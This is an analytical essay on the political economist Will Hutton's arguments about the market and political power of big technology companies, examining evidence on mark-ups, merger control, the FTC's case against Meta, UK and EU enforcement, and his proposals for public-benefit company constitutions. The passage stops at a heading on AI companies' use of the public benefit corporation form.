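# Will Hutton on the power of big technology companies and how to govern them

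## Who Will Hutton is and how he thinks technology companies gain power

Will Hutton (born 1950) is a British political economist and journalist who writes a column for The Observer, a Sunday newspaper. In work from 2018 onwards, he argues that a few digital companies, among them Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, turn the size of their networks into economic power and then into political influence. He wants stronger competition law, company constitutions that commit these firms to the public good, and enforcement by bodies that cover more than one country.

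Hutton studied sociology and economics at Bristol, sold shares for a stockbroker, took an MBA and then spent ten years at the BBC, where he covered economics for the programme Newsnight. He edited The Observer from 1996 to 1998, ran the Work Foundation, a body concerned with working life, from 2000 to 2008, and was principal of Hertford College, Oxford, from 2011 to 2020. His best-known book, *The State We're In* (1995), is a social democratic critique of Britain in the 1990s. In it he criticises short-termism and argues for stakeholder capitalism, an economy in which companies answer to employees, customers and the wider society as well as to shareholders. His writing on technology companies applies the same idea to them.

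He also co-founded the Big Innovation Centre, which grew out of the Work Foundation, and in 2018 he chaired its steering group. The centre was the secretary and research hub for the all-party parliamentary groups (informal groups of MPs and peers from several parties) on AI and on blockchain. Hutton and the centre's chief executive, Birgitte Andersen, wrote the foreword to Cowen and Blond's *"Technopoly" and what to do about it* (2018), a report from the think tank ResPublica that the centre supported. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer, and Phillip Blond wrote the rest of the report, which uses "technopoly" to mean dominance by a few technology companies. Two months later, when Apple became the first company worth a trillion dollars, Hutton called such companies "technopolists" in The Guardian's *There’s ingenuity behind Apple’s great success* (2018), an Observer column on the two papers' shared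 website.

### How scale turns into market power

Every wave of technology disrupts the firms that did well from the last one, and Andersen and Hutton see that disruption as one of capitalism's virtues. They write in the foreword that digital technology worries them because the firms that win in one wave may be able to prevent the next.

A company first gains a lead by building the fastest-growing network of users. Andersen and Hutton call this first-mover advantage, and they say it puts the company on its way to monopoly. The company then entrenches itself by making its services as distinctive and as hard to reproduce as it can. The term "first mover" is loose, because Facebook came after Myspace and Google was not the first search engine. The argument depends on whose network grows fastest while users are still choosing, which is hard to know until they have chosen. Hutton points out that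 Apple came close to bankruptcy in the 1990s, before Facebook existed.

A network effect then protects the lead, because a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Facebook's members come for one another, while on Amazon buyers attract sellers and sellers attract buyers. According to Andersen and Hutton, people first join a platform because it is innovative, which makes it ubiquitous, and then use it because it is ubiquitous, even if the innovation has stopped.

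Suppose one messaging service has 10 users and another has 20. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so the larger service has 190 and the smaller has 45, a more than fourfold difference with only twice the users. Someone choosing between them can reach 20 people on one and 10 on the other, and may well pick the larger even if the smaller has better software. Counting links overstates the effect, because most people want to reach a few dozen friends and colleagues. A small service can suit a circle of friends perfectly well if all of them join.

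Next, unit costs fall as the company grows. Economists used to be reassured by the idea that companies become less efficient as they grow, which would limit any monopoly. Andersen and Hutton think this no longer holds in digital markets, because each further unit costs less to produce, "almost indefinitely". To continue the illustration, suppose a service costs £100 million a year to run whatever its size, plus £1 a year for each user.

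| Users | Average cost per user |
|---|---|
| 1 million | £101 |
| 10 million | £11 |
| 100 million | £2 |
| 1 billion | £1.10 |

The average cost per user keeps falling as a company grows, but the savings shrink. Growing from 1 million to 10 million users saves £90 per user, while growing from 100 million to 1 billion saves 90p. A rival with 100 million users has closed most of the cost gap, so if it still cannot compete, the network effect is the more likely reason.

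Size also lets a company bundle its services into a "walled garden" that customers struggle to leave. Andersen and Hutton treat this as one of the network effects that the economist Brian Arthur warned about in the internet's early years, but the two are better kept separate, because a customer whose photographs, messages and payments are all with one company would find it troublesome to move even if nobody else used the service. Cowen and Blond also point to economies of scope, which means that a company's average costs fall when it produces more types of product. An established platform can therefore often add a service more cheaply than a newcomer can start one.

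Data is another source of power. Hutton says Google's users get free searches in exchange for letting an unaccountable company harvest information about them. The clearest account of how such data increases market power is in Prospect's *Inequality just went stratospheric. Can we bring it down to earth?* (2021): the more data Amazon gathers, the better its product gets, which brings more customers and more data. Andersen and Hutton are more concerned with who owns the information, the question behind their proposed Data Charter. A company that has grown this large also has the money to buy young firms that might have become rivals. Hutton wants competition authorities to stop these "kill in the crib" acquisitions.

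### From market power to political influence

In the Apple column, Hutton extends his account from the market to the rest of society. Platforms turn workers into contractors and manage them by text message. Companies avoid taxes. The high street is emptying, and newspapers are close to collapse. Platforms record people's tastes and secretly sell this information to political as well as commercial advertisers. He writes that even democracy is at risk.

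The items on his list do not all have the same cause. A delivery company can use contractors because employment law permits it, whether or not it has a large network, and multinationals avoided tax long before they had platforms. Scale explains more of what has happened to the press. According to Andersen and Hutton, Google and Facebook receive half of all digital advertising revenue. Cowen and Blond argue that money that would have paid for reporting therefore goes to the platforms, which also decide which stories people see. They think whoever controls visibility online ends up shaping what people think. They repeat an estimate that Facebook alone took £20 million of the Guardian's digital advertising revenue. Hutton has an interest in this part of the argument because he writes for newspapers, but the lost revenue is real.

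There is less evidence for the last step, from what people see to how they vote. Andersen and Hutton mention Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, and Hutton calls the manipulation of opinion in the Brexit referendum shocking. Neither text estimates how many votes such methods changed.

Hutton wants to keep these services. He accepts that Google's size makes it the world's leading search engine and that Amazon's size makes its goods so cheap. "We want these benefits, but we want fairness and accountability too," he writes. In the foreword, he and Andersen list lower business costs, new kinds of business and possibly much faster economic growth among the gains from digital technology, and they say they want policy to unleash the digital economy. But if users value a network because everyone is on it, a remedy that shrinks the network also takes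 away some of that value. The writer in Prospect presses this point by asking whether life would be better with one's friends spread over more social media accounts.

### The evidence on mark-ups

Market power should show up in prices, so economists usually look for it in the mark-up, the ratio of a product's price to its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Cowen and Blond report that the average American firm charged 18% above marginal cost in 1980 and 67% above it in 2014.

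Those figures come from a working paper, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker and Eeckhout, 2017). They cover firms across the whole American economy, and Cowen and Blond concede that nobody had commissioned similar research in Britain. De Loecker and Eeckhout also found that mark-ups tended to be higher in smaller firms, so the figures support the argument about technology giants less clearly than one might expect.

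The published version, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), reports a somewhat smaller rise in mark-ups, from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, and a pattern closer to Hutton's. The median firm's mark-up did not change. A few large firms raised theirs sharply, while most others lost market share. Overheads grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, but mark-ups grew by more, and the average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%. De Loecker and colleagues take no position in the article on how far new technology or weaker competition enforcement caused the change.

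Company accounts do not list marginal cost, so economists have to infer it. The formula that De Loecker and colleagues use is

mark-up = output elasticity × (sales ÷ cost of goods sold),

where the output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm spends 1% more on the inputs that count as cost of goods sold. With an elasticity of 0.85, a firm whose goods cost 70% of its sales has a mark-up of about 1.21, or 21%. If the goods cost only 53% of sales, the mark-up is about 1.60. Anything that lowers recorded costs relative to sales will therefore look like market power, including a change in bookkeeping or in the sample of firms.

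The main dispute is about the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran the analysis and found that De Loecker and colleagues had dropped 27% of the available observations through restrictions they did not report. The restriction that mattered removed firms, including Ford, Delta and UPS, in years when they did not list selling and administrative expenses separately. The mark-up formula does not use that item, and the missing firms tended to have lower mark-ups, increasingly so. When Benkard and colleagues restored these observations and excluded finance, they found that the average mark-up rose only from just below 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016.

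They set finance aside because the database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as part of the cost of goods sold. By that measure, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a mark-up of 2,130% in 2016. De Loecker and his co-authors replied that outliers in pharmaceuticals drove the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and found the same pattern.

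Other choices matter just as much. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole literature and calls the evidence for rising mark-ups "far from settled". It cites a comparison by co-author James Traina covering 1950 to 2016. Mark-ups rise from 1.19 to 1.45 when costs include only the cost of goods sold, but from 1.15 to 1.17 when they also include marketing, executive salaries, research and other operating expenses. In American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, mark-ups nearly double if economists infer them from labour, but fall by half if they use materials. However, when De Loecker and colleagues treated overheads as a separate input, mark-ups still rose from 0.98 to 1.32.

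For digital companies there is a further difficulty, which the invented service above makes plain. With 10 million users its average cost is £11 and its marginal cost is £1. A price of £11 would only just cover its costs, yet that price is eleven times marginal cost. Fernald and colleagues give the general relation:

returns to scale ÷ mark-up = 1 − profit share of revenue,

where returns to scale means average cost divided by marginal cost. In the example that is 11 ÷ 11 = 1, so the profit share is zero. The falling unit costs that Hutton describes will thus produce high mark-ups by themselves, with or without monopoly profits. Cowen and Blond saw the problem. They warn that a software firm may need high mark-ups to pay for its initial investment, and they turn to dividends, which had risen along with mark-ups, as a sign that profits had grown too.

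If mark-ups rose only a little, that weakens Hutton's argument less than Cowen's and Blond's. He cites the 18% and 67% figures in neither the foreword nor the column, and an average over the whole American economy is a poor test of a claim about half a dozen companies. Part of the original finding also holds in the fuller sample. Existing firms' own mark-ups fell on average, but sales moved towards firms with high mark-ups, and the highest mark-ups still rose, though by about half as much as in the original finding. That looks more like a few companies pulling ahead than a general decline in competition. Findings from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK body that reviews mergers and enforces competition law, support Hutton more directly. The CMA studied Google and Facebook themselves and concluded, as Prospect reports, that they had "entrenched market power" resting on "self-reinforcing"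 forces.

### Does AI development tend to monopoly?

Andersen and Hutton make their claim about AI mostly by implication. In the foreword they quote a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI might double growth rates in advanced economies within twenty years, and add that "other technologies" offer similar opportunities but "also harbour similar monopolistic dynamics". They do say outright that AI helps large companies keep their costs down as they expand. In 2018 this was a guess about the future, but we can now compare each step of their account with the industry that has developed since.

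The network effect is the weakest match. A person who asks a chatbot to check a contract gets much the same answer whether the chatbot has a million other users or a billion, and can ask a competitor the same question a minute later. User data may improve a model, so the data feedback loop could still operate. Unit costs are a partial match. Training a leading model is a large fixed cost, which favours large companies, but every answer also uses computing power, so serving one more user costs more than it does for a social network.

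Concentration is easier to find in what developers need to train models. The AI Now Institute, an American research group and a firm critic of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the belief in ever-larger models benefits the biggest technology companies because they control the computing power, data, skilled staff and routes to customers. In 2023 newcomers had seemed likely to disrupt the market. Two years later the institute's list of leading players was Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it noted that Microsoft had backed OpenAI while Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic. It put OpenAI's losses at $5 billion and its valuation at $300 billion, which suggests how much capital a challenger would need. The institute also doubted that the technology worked well. Later models have made that judgement outdated, but the argument about concentration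 does not depend on it.

The market for models looks more competitive. The AI Now Institute's own list has six companies, several of which sell chatbots that do much the same work. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so others can run the models on their own machines. The companies' accounts in 2025 didn't look like a monopolist's either. According to the institute, the companies lost money on every user they gained. Those losses could be a sign of hard competition, or the companies could be accepting them to gain a position from which they hope to charge more later.

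Competition of this kind favours wealthy companies, because a developer that wants to stay ahead must keep paying for the next model. Even with free model weights, a business still needs chips and data centres to serve millions of people. The AI Now Institute argues that the large technology firms gain from the building of data centres even if the AI boom disappoints.

Political concern has also shifted to the owners of computing power. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, warns that concentrating power in the "hyperscalers", the operators of the largest data centres, risks a return to the tainted democracy of America's Gilded Age. Hutton's suspicion therefore fits the owners of computing power better than the developers of models, although the two groups overlap considerably. Google is both, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in the developers that rent their machines.

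## Hutton's case for stronger competition law

Hutton calls competition policy "the first line of resistance" to the technology giants. In his column for The Guardian, he complains that it stops at national borders, is based on nineteenth-century economics and works too slowly. He outlines what he wants briefly and leaves most of the detail to Cowen and Blond, whose report he endorses. Two of their harsher proposals appear in neither his column nor his foreword.

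| Proposal | Hutton | Cowen and Blond |
|---|---|---|
| Count lost choice and innovation as harm | Yes | Yes, as separate factors |
| Change merger thresholds | Wants the CMA to review them | Want a threshold based on price paid |
| Block takeovers of young rivals | Yes | Yes |
| Enforce the law faster | Yes | Yes, with specialist teams |
| Let small firms cooperate | Yes | Yes, under CMA guidance |
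| Police competition across borders | Yes, as a necessity | Yes, though critical of the EU's system |
| Strip offenders of their profits | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Break companies up | Not mentioned | In extreme cases |

### Counting choice and innovation as harm

Competition authorities mostly judge a merger by the consumer welfare standard, which in practice means its likely effect on prices. According to the UK House of Lords report *Regulating in a digital world*, officials usually consider whether the companies would pass savings on to customers and whether newcomers could still enter the market. This analysis works badly for a search engine or a social network, because the price is zero both before and after the merger.

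Hutton would broaden consumer welfare to include choice and innovation, whereas Cowen and Blond treat them as separate factors. They ask for "equal weight" in one place but write elsewhere that innovation should override efficiency. If a merger would save customers £50 million a year but close one of only two research programmes in its field, regulators would block it under the second rule but might allow it under the first. Cowen and Blond think ministers could make the change without new legislation, through the government's strategic steer to the CMA. But a steer that mentioned innovation had been in place since 2013, and by their own account it had made no discernible difference.

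Their best example is Google's 2011 purchase of BeatThatQuote, a small British insurance site. The Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, cleared the deal because it reasoned that Google would lose more advertising revenue by pushing rival sites down its results than it would gain from promoting its own. According to Cowen and Blond, Google almost immediately ranked BeatThatQuote above more relevant competitors. Officials could estimate the lost advertising but had no comparable figure for what Google would gain over the years by keeping rivals low in its results, so they gave that gain too little weight.

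Innovation is no easier to estimate. Cowen and Blond cite a finding by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, so an authority cannot assume that adding a competitor will increase innovation. Amazon's $13.7 billion purchase of the grocer Whole Foods shows the difficulty. Cowen and Blond call the deal anti-competitive but admit that it would take a brave official to block a company for fear that it might serve customers better. When the deal was announced, Amazon's shares gained $11 billion in value and Walmart's fell, as one would expect if investors foresaw better groceries, weaker competition or both. A broader test would let officials consider more kinds of harm, but they would still have to predict them.

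### Merger thresholds and the WhatsApp takeover

An authority can block a takeover only if it has the power to review the deal, and that power often depends on the companies' sales. In 2014 the European Commission's main test required at least two of the companies to have sales of more than €250 million each in the EU. An alternative test lowered that figure to €100 million.

Facebook agreed that February to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, which had about 450 million users and charged them roughly a dollar a year. WhatsApp's revenue for 2013 was $10.2 million, so Facebook was paying about 1,900 times annual sales, or $42 per user, for a company far too small to meet either test. Turnover, a reasonable guide to the importance of a steelmaker, is a poor guide to that of a young internet company that is gathering users first and plans to earn money from them later.

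Cowen and Blond recommend a threshold based on the value of the deal, like the €400 million one Germany had recently introduced. The WhatsApp deal would have exceeded that many times over. Andersen and Hutton ask only that the CMA review its turnover thresholds. The Economist, which is well outside Hutton's political circle, also urges authorities in *How to tame the tech titans* to examine purchases of small companies that could become long-term threats. It suggests that such scrutiny might have stopped Facebook from buying Instagram and Google from buying the navigation service Waze.

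However, the Commission did review Facebook's takeover of WhatsApp. Britain, Spain and Cyprus each had the power to examine the deal under national law, and the Commission took the case over from them. Facebook asked for this referral, although Cowen and Blond write that complaints from third parties led to it. The Commission cleared the takeover in October 2014.

The Commission had good information about who used the two services. Between 70% and 90% of WhatsApp's users were already on Facebook, and 60% to 70% of Facebook Messenger's active users also used WhatsApp. Cowen and Blond take these figures as evidence that the services competed directly. The Commission thought that people were using the services side by side and could easily move between them. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.6% of the purchase price, for misleading it about how easily Facebook could match the two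 sets of accounts, but the clearance stood. A lower threshold would have made no difference to this deal, because the officials who examined it saw no reason to stop it.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the merger thresholds from January 2025, though not all in the direction Hutton wanted. It raised the ordinary turnover threshold for the company being bought from £70 million to £100 million. But it also let the CMA review a deal when one company has at least a third of the UK supply of some product and UK turnover above £350 million, provided the other has a link to the UK. Under this new test, the target's own sales don't matter, and the two companies need not already compete. The Act also requires companies that the CMA designates as having "strategic market status" to report certain deals worth £25 million or more before completing them. The CMA designated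 Google and Apple in October 2025, but not Meta, Facebook's parent company.

### Did any authority "lift a finger"?

Hutton writes that Google and Amazon bought many small companies that might have challenged them, and that "no national competition authority lifted a finger". This is not literally true. The Office of Fair Trading examined BeatThatQuote, and it examined and cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US competition authorities, approved the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

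But it was a fair complaint about results. *Unlocking Digital Competition*, a 2019 review for the British government led by the economist Jason Furman, counted more than 400 acquisitions by the five largest technology companies over ten years. Authorities had blocked none of them and had never reviewed many of them. The FTC later found that the same five companies had made 616 deals between 2010 and 2019 that its ordinary rules did not require them to report.

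Hutton also calls "kill in the crib" a "self-acknowledged" strategy, which goes too far. Cowen and Blond trace the phrase to an American critic of the companies. They quote Google's Eric Schmidt admitting that Google had decided to speed up its purchases of companies below the American notification threshold. That was a way to avoid delay and scrutiny, but Schmidt did not say Google bought these companies to get rid of them.

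There is little evidence on how often big technology companies buy firms to remove a competitor. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch followed 175 companies that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued most of the products under their original names, but Gautier and Lamesch found only one case that might have been a purchase of this kind. In the others, the buyer seemed to want the staff, the technology or the patents. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that between 5% and 7% of acquisitions in the American drug industry were made to remove a competitor. Drug projects are easier to classify because researchers can see which disease a drug targets and how it works, whereas it is much harder to know how a two-year-old photo app would have developed.

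The phrase also describes the best-known cases poorly. Facebook didn't shut Instagram or WhatsApp, and both grew much larger under its ownership. If the public lost anything, it was competition between the apps' owners, and a count of closed products doesn't measure that. So the low numbers in these studies are not enough to decide the question in the companies' favour.

### The case against Meta

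The most thorough test of Hutton's complaint was an American court case. At the end of 2020, the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had once approved. It argued that Facebook had bought them to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for sharing with friends. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

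The ruling depends largely on which apps compete with Facebook. The FTC counted Instagram, Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube because Facebook and Instagram had changed. Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They mostly watch short videos by strangers, much as they would on TikTok.

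With both rivals included, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent on these apps. Without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, down from an estimated 58% in 2022. Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75% of its market. He also rejected the argument that Meta's high profits proved a monopoly, since good management or successful investment could explain them. Meta's projected returns had risen even as its business moved away from sharing between friends, the market the FTC said it monopolized.

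Some of the evidence concerned what people did when an app became unavailable, for example during an outage at Meta or after India banned TikTok. If they move to another app, the two are substitutes. This reasoning is open to what economists call the "cellophane fallacy". A monopolist may already have raised its price, or let its product get worse, until customers are ready to leave for poor alternatives. Their willingness to switch is then a result of the monopolist's conduct and does not prove that it faces healthy competition. The FTC raised this objection at trial without success. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the appeal, also argues that Boasberg relied too heavily on Meta's experiments on how users shift their time.

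Boasberg did not decide whether buying WhatsApp had harmed competition. American law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so he required proof that Meta was a monopoly in 2025, regardless of whether it had been one in 2014. The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, reports the FTC's argument that the relevant date was when it sued. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports Meta's reply in August that posts by friends had become a small fraction of what its users see. The case was still open in October, when MediaPost published *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

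The ruling counts against one part of Hutton's diagnosis, the fear that the winners of one wave of technology can prevent the next. TikTok reached the United States only in 2018, and by early 2025 it had more than 170 million monthly users there, despite Facebook's huge network. It could grow quickly because it chose videos by a viewer's interests, so a new user did not need friends on the app. But the case supports Hutton on remedies. If an authority waits to see whether a takeover does harm, the market may change before it can prove anything, which is a good reason to examine takeovers strictly at the start.

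### Speed and penalties

Hutton wants enforcement to be fast and tough. Cowen and Blond show why with the Commission's case over Google Shopping, a price-comparison service. The case concerned conduct from 2008. Competitors complained in 2009, and the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. A small competitor could easily have gone out of business in that time. Cowen and Blond blame officials who aim for a perfect decision, new teams for each case, and leaders with little litigation experience. They want permanent teams for each industry and more use of outside experts.

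Under the 2024 Act, by contrast, the CMA first decides whether a company has strategic market status. It can then set rules for future conduct without proving that the company broke the law in the past. The investigations of Google's search business and of Apple's and Google's mobile platforms each took about nine months. Designation changes nothing for users until the CMA imposes requirements.

Hutton's example of tough enforcement is the £3.8 billion (€4.34 billion) that the Commission fined Google in July 2018 for using its Android phone software to protect its search engine. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of $30.7 billion that year after setting aside $5.1 billion for the fine. The fine cost it about 14% of what it would otherwise have earned, or seven weeks' profit. The company earned about $96 billion between 2011, when the Commission said the abuse began, and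 the end of 2017. The fine was about 5% of that total, and an EU court later reduced it slightly. These percentages show that Google could comfortably afford the fine, but not whether breaking the law was profitable, because most of those profits had nothing to do with the abuse.

Cowen and Blond would go further and strip offenders of the profits from their wrongdoing. Damages at present depend on what the victims lost, and few victims can afford to sue. But taking away the profit is not enough to deter a company that might escape detection. If *g* is the gain from an abuse and *p* the chance of punishment, the penalty has to satisfy

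penalty > *g* ÷ *p*.

If an abuse earns £1 billion and the company has an even chance of being caught, a £1 billion penalty would still leave it £500 million ahead on average. The total penalty would have to exceed £2 billion to deter the abuse. If the company paid ten years later, that figure would rise to about £4.3 billion, because at an interest rate of 8% a pound paid in ten years costs only 46p today. The faster enforcement Hutton demands would therefore also make existing fines a stronger deterrent.

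The most drastic penalty is a break-up. ResPublica's *Facebook and Google must end anti-competitive practices or face being broken up* (2018), the press release for Cowen and Blond's report, reserves it for "extreme circumstances". American judges have been reluctant to order one even after finding a monopoly. The American Bazaar notes that Google lost two monopoly cases, over search and online advertising, but a judge declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides have appealed in the search case, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

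### Letting small firms cooperate

Hutton also wants small companies to be able to "band together to challenge technopoly". A law against collusion can discourage alliances that might build a network large enough to compete. Andersen and Hutton call the power of such alliances countervailing power, and think encouraging it is as important as limiting the monopolist's power.

Since 2004, companies in the EU have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. Cowen and Blond point out that a large company can easily pay lawyers to do this, while a start-up may give up the idea. They want small businesses to be able to notify the CMA of an agreement and receive protection, a "safe harbour", under its guidance.

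Ten local taxi firms might want to compete with Uber through a shared app. Sharing the software and map data should cause no trouble. But passengers expect to see one price before they book, and if the ten firms agree on fares, they have formed a cartel. Cowen and Blond would still prohibit price-fixing. Hutton doesn't say which kinds of cooperation he would allow, and a successful alliance would eventually outgrow any exemption meant for small firms. The proposal would work best with a limit on combined market share and a date for review.

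### Policing across borders

Hutton believes that only a force as large as these companies can check them, and that no nation state is large enough. He wrote in The Guardian that the EU could fine Google billions, but "the UK alone is defenceless". Britain's actions since leaving the EU's merger system at the end of 2020 have given him reason to reconsider.

In 2021 the CMA ordered Facebook to sell Giphy, a library of animated images that had not yet sold advertising in Britain, and Facebook eventually did so at a heavy loss. In April 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard because of its likely effect on cloud gaming, in which players stream games over the internet. The European Commission accepted promises from Microsoft and approved the deal, while the FTC failed to persuade an American court to halt it. Microsoft then agreed to transfer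 Activision's streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to another publisher, Ubisoft, and the CMA approved the revised deal in October. Brexit had made it possible for one medium-sized country to change a worldwide takeover, since under the EU's one-stop system the Commission alone would have reviewed a deal of that size.

The CMA has considerable legal powers, including the power under the 2024 Act to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but its political position is weaker. In January 2025 ministers who wanted faster economic growth replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. In February President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations harmed American companies. A year later the CMA sought commitments from Apple and Google about their app stores instead of imposing binding requirements, although it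 had also proposed formal rules for Google's search engine. In April 2026 the CMA's senior director of digital markets was still working to put the new regime into practice (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

Scale still matters, as Hutton argued, although "defenceless" was the wrong word. Trump threatened the EU as well, after it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, but a bloc of 27 countries can withstand a trade dispute better than Britain can. Cooperation would also spare companies from contradictory orders. However, a country that had to wait for its partners could not have acted alone against Microsoft.

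### Tirole's more cautious approach

Jean Tirole, the French economist who won the 2014 Nobel prize for his work on market power and regulation, shares much of Hutton's diagnosis but is more careful about remedies. In *Competition and the Industrial Challenge for the Digital Age* (2023), he is wary of break-ups. When the American authorities split up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s, they could separate local lines from long-distance service because the technology had been stable for decades. Digital services change so quickly that a sensible dividing line may be out of date before the court case ends. He also doubts that governments could regulate global platforms as they do water companies, since no national regulator sees all the platforms' costs.

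Tirole prefers what he calls participative antitrust, in which companies and others propose rules and the authority gives an opinion that does not bind it permanently. This resembles the guidance that Cowen and Blond want for small firms. Tirole would also require a dominant platform that wants to buy a potential rival to show that the deal is beneficial, which would make such deals easier to stop. This would address the problem in the WhatsApp case better than a new threshold, because the side that has to prove its case usually loses when nobody can predict what a young company will become.

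Hutton and Tirole agree that authorities should protect future innovation as well as low prices, and be much more suspicious when a dominant company buys a young one. Tirole pays closer attention to how overly strict rules would affect start-ups. Investors often back a new company in the hope of selling it to a giant, so a ban on such sales could mean fewer new companies. The same hope can lead founders to copy an existing product just to be bought out, which does customers little good. Hutton wants authorities to block takeovers "to allow innovation to grow", but he does not consider how much of that innovation depends on the prospect of a sale.

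## Public-interest duties, data rights and company ownership

Competition law governs how a company grows and treats its rivals. If an authority split a social network into four, each part could still collect its members' messages and sell what it learned to a political campaign. In their foreword to Cowen and Blond's report, Andersen and Hutton therefore write that better competition policy, "although critically important, will not be enough". They also want stronger checks inside companies and clear rules on who owns personal data.

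### A public purpose in the company's constitution

Hutton's main proposal in his Guardian column on Apple is that every company that collects and distributes data should declare in its articles of association, the document that sets its internal rules, that its "overriding purpose is to deliver public benefit". Each company should also create systems that hold it to account and give people redress. Hutton thinks Britain is too weak to insist on this alone, so he wants the EU to require digital platforms to become public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose founding documents commit them to a stated public benefit. He would extend the principle to anyone who publishes information, with a duty to provide true content.

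If public benefit is "overriding", directors must put it before profit. For example, if a video app found that switching off autoplay for teenagers would help them sleep but cut its revenue by 2%, its directors would have to switch it off. But Hutton neither defines public benefit nor says who decides when two benefits conflict. Amazon could argue that its low prices are a public benefit, and Hutton would have to agree, since he wants to keep them.

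He also leaves each platform to design the system that will hold it to account. Seven months earlier, he had been more specific about water, energy and rail companies in The Guardian's *We can undo privatisation. And it won't cost us a penny* (2018). Each utility would become a "public benefit company" and put profit second. Its licence would require it to give the government a "foundation share", which would allow the government to appoint independent directors. These directors would consult consumer groups and report every year to an office of public services. If the company broke its promises, it could be sued and, after persistent neglect, taken into public ownership.

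These arrangements would be harder to apply to a platform. A government can withhold the licence a water company needs, but a search engine doesn't need one. The EU could most easily impose a new company constitution on a platform's European subsidiary, but the American parent would still own the subsidiary and design the product. To change the parent's constitution as well, the EU would have to make the change a condition of doing business in Europe, and its member states would have to agree on who appointed the directors.

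Hutton promises that shareholders would keep their votes and dividends, which is why he expects no compensation to be due. But shareholders who elect most of the board can replace directors who they think give the public purpose too much weight. Independent directors could prevent this only if they had enough votes, or if somebody outside the company acted on their reports.

The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Will Hutton's latest bright idea* rejects his claim that the plan would cost taxpayers nothing. Suppose a utility earns £100 million a year and investors want a 5% return, so its shares are worth £2 billion. If the new duties cost £20 million a year, the shares fall to £1.6 billion. The Treasury spends nothing, but the owners, who may include pension funds, lose £400 million and have a reason to sue. The plan would still cost less than buying the companies, which Hutton estimated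 would cost £170 billion or more.

Both proposals are part of Hutton's longer campaign on company purpose. He based the utilities plan on the work of the Purposeful Company Taskforce, a Big Innovation Centre project. Others had similar ideas. According to the British Academy's *Towards an Inclusive Economy*, a government advisory panel recommended in December 2016 that ministers explore a "benefit company" status in English law. The British Academy's *Policy & Practice for Purposeful Business* calls for regulators to require utilities, banks and other licensed companies to adopt public purposes.

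Hutton's book *This Time No Mistakes* (2024) sets out the political philosophy behind this. Stephens (2024), in an LSE review of the book, describes that philosophy as a combination of social democracy and progressive liberalism. Peat (2024), in The London Economic, identifies the book's theme as stakeholder capitalism, which the platform proposal would write into companies' constitutions.

### How American law differs

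Hutton borrowed the name of an American legal form that is much weaker than his version. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit. The statute does not rank the public benefit first.

| | Hutton's plan for utilities | Hutton's plan for platforms | Delaware law |
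|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, through the licence | Yes, across the EU | No |
| Public benefit and profit | Public benefit comes first | Public benefit comes first | Directors balance them |
| Who checks? | Independent directors and a public office | Systems the company creates | Directors, who report to shareholders every two years |
| Who can sue? | Not specified | Not specified | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
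| Last resort | Public ownership | Not specified | A court order |

Shareholders in a listed company can sue over the balancing duty only if they together hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A user whom the company has harmed cannot sue to enforce its promise to humanity, but can still sue under other laws, such as those on negligence or consumer protection, as they could with any company. Shareholders can also vote to give up the form.

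### What the form has done at three AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all chose some version of this form although no law required it, so their experience is better evidence about the voluntary American form than about Hutton's compulsory one.

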